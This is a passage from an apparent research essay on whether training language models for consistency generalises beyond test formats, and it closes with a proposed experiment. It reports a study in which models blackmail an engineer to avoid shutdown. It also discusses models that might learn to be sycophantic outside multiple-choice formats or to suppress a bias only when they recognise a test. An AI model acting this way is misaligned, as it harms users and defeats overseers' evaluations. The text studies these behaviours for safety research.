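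In a closer case, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety training of recent language models. The researchers studied fictional dilemmas where a model can pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. They faced the same question of whether training fixes a behavior in general or only on cases like the test, though they did not use paired prompts.

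They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaved well. This only lowered its rate of misbehavior on the test from 22 to 15 percent. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered it to about 3 percent, and adding more of the same data lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

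A dataset less similar to the test worked better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the model has nothing to gain and takes no action. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like the test, and also gave the best overall result on an audit. A likely reason is that the advice data taught principles that apply in both settings. Response quality also mattered a great deal. Misbehavior was about 1 percent when Claude rewrote the responses in a final step to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, and 19 percent without that step.

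Two smaller findings resemble failures to stay consistent when the wording changes. In one of the dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Models trained on documents about Claude's values also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. This gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that did much better on the dilemmas.

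Kutasov and colleagues also conclude that earlier safety training, almost all of it on ordinary chats, carried over poorly to situations where the model uses tools. The model improved faster on the dilemmas when the training prompts included tool descriptions and more varied background instructions, even though it never needed the tools. So irrelevant variety in the training data can help a behavior carry over to new situations, much as varied wordings of a cue helped BCT.

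### Consistency that appears only in tests

Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like those in the test can make misbehavior harder to find without making it much rarer, because the test no longer detects it. The same could happen with preference reversals.

Suppose paired training uses only multiple-choice questions, while other training rewards the model for pleasing users in ordinary conversation. A model could satisfy both by ignoring the user's opinion whenever a prompt contains lettered options and following it otherwise. The paired loss would be zero because no training pair would elicit the sycophancy, and a multiple-choice test would miss it for the same reason. The model could learn this behavior without intending to deceive anyone, simply by learning that the format predicts which behavior training rewards.

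Standard framing tests are easy to recognize because they tend to have round numbers, two neat options and a familiar story. Bose's experiment suggests that recognition can affect the result, since gpt-oss-120B showed a framing effect only when the prompt named the famous study. A model could also learn to suppress the effect when it recognizes the test.

One check is to present the same options both as a test question and within an ordinary request, such as a memo the user wants help finishing. Suppose training shrinks the gap between the model's choices under gain and loss wording from 50 to 5 percentage points on test questions, but only from 40 to 38 in memos. Someone who saw only the test question results would wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

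The invariance may not have spread to memos, so this result would not prove that the model reacts to being tested. An experimenter could separate these explanations by asking the same question in each frame, with and without a remark that the conversation is an evaluation. If the gap between frames is smaller with the remark, the model is responding to the sign of a test. Developers could train against this difference too, but they would then need new signs of a test to check whether the training had worked.

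### An experiment with a fixed amount of data

Existing studies rarely vary only the number of frame or cue types. An experiment that did so could distinguish general coherence from memorized invariance more clearly than current evidence does.

Researchers could start with twelve kinds of prompt variation, divided into two families of six. Variations in the first family would add a cue, such as a suggested answer, an appeal to authority or an irrelevant fact. Those in the second would change how the prompt presents the choice, such as through gain and loss wording, option order or units of measurement. The researchers would train separate copies of a model on one, two, three or six kinds from a single family, and test every copy on both families.

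Each copy would get 6,000 pairs built from the same questions, so a copy trained on six kinds of pairs would get 1,000 of each. The total number of different wordings should also stay the same. Chua and colleagues found that more wordings of a single cue improve transfer, so a benefit from more wordings could otherwise be mistaken for a benefit from more kinds.

Holding out a whole family of frames matters because training on more kinds of frame also makes it more likely that one of them resembles the test. A model that learned only to ignore suggestions and similar text would improve on held-out cues as it trained on more cues, but it would not improve on gain and loss wording. Repeating the training with different random selections of frames would keep the result from depending on one lucky choice.

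The training method would have to be the same for every kind. Rate matching toward the average over versions would work, since it doesn't need a neutral prompt. A control would train on the same questions and the same number of samples, without any variation in presentation. For each untrained kind $j$, the transfer after training on $k$ kinds is

$$T_j(k) = 1 - \frac{G_j(k)}{G_j(\text{control})}$$

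where $G_j$ is the average squared gap between the model's rates of choice in the two versions, with sampling noise subtracted. $T_j$ is 0 if paired training adds nothing to the control and 1 if it removes the whole effect. A model that makes the same choice on every question would also score 1, so the researchers would need to check that its choices still differ sensibly between questions.

If the model has only memorized invariances, $T_j$ should stay near zero for the untrained family, however many kinds of variation the model trained on. If it has learned general coherence, $T_j$ should rise with $k$ in both families, and cycles among three options should become rarer. If $T_j$ rises only within the trained family, the model has learned something broader than a list of variations but narrower than general coherence.

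Researchers could test actions by having the same model act as an agent that manages an emergency budget and must order one of two programs through a purchasing tool. Each scenario would have two briefings, one describing the programs by lives saved and the other by lives lost, and the researchers would record which program the agent ordered, regardless of its explanation. With 500 scenarios and one order per briefing, the standard error of the average gap between frames would be at most about 3 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points would be easy to detect. The researchers would also have to measure the gap before training, since a model whose orders never depended on the frame would have no gap to reduce.

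The researchers should also write down their predictions in advance, as Gupta and colleagues did for their comparison of four methods. Only 14 of their 27 scored predictions held. If the gaps in both answers and orders shrank in scenarios unlike any in training, it would be hard to argue that the model had only memorized invariance. If only the gap in answers shrank, the training would have changed what the model says about the programs but not which one it buys.
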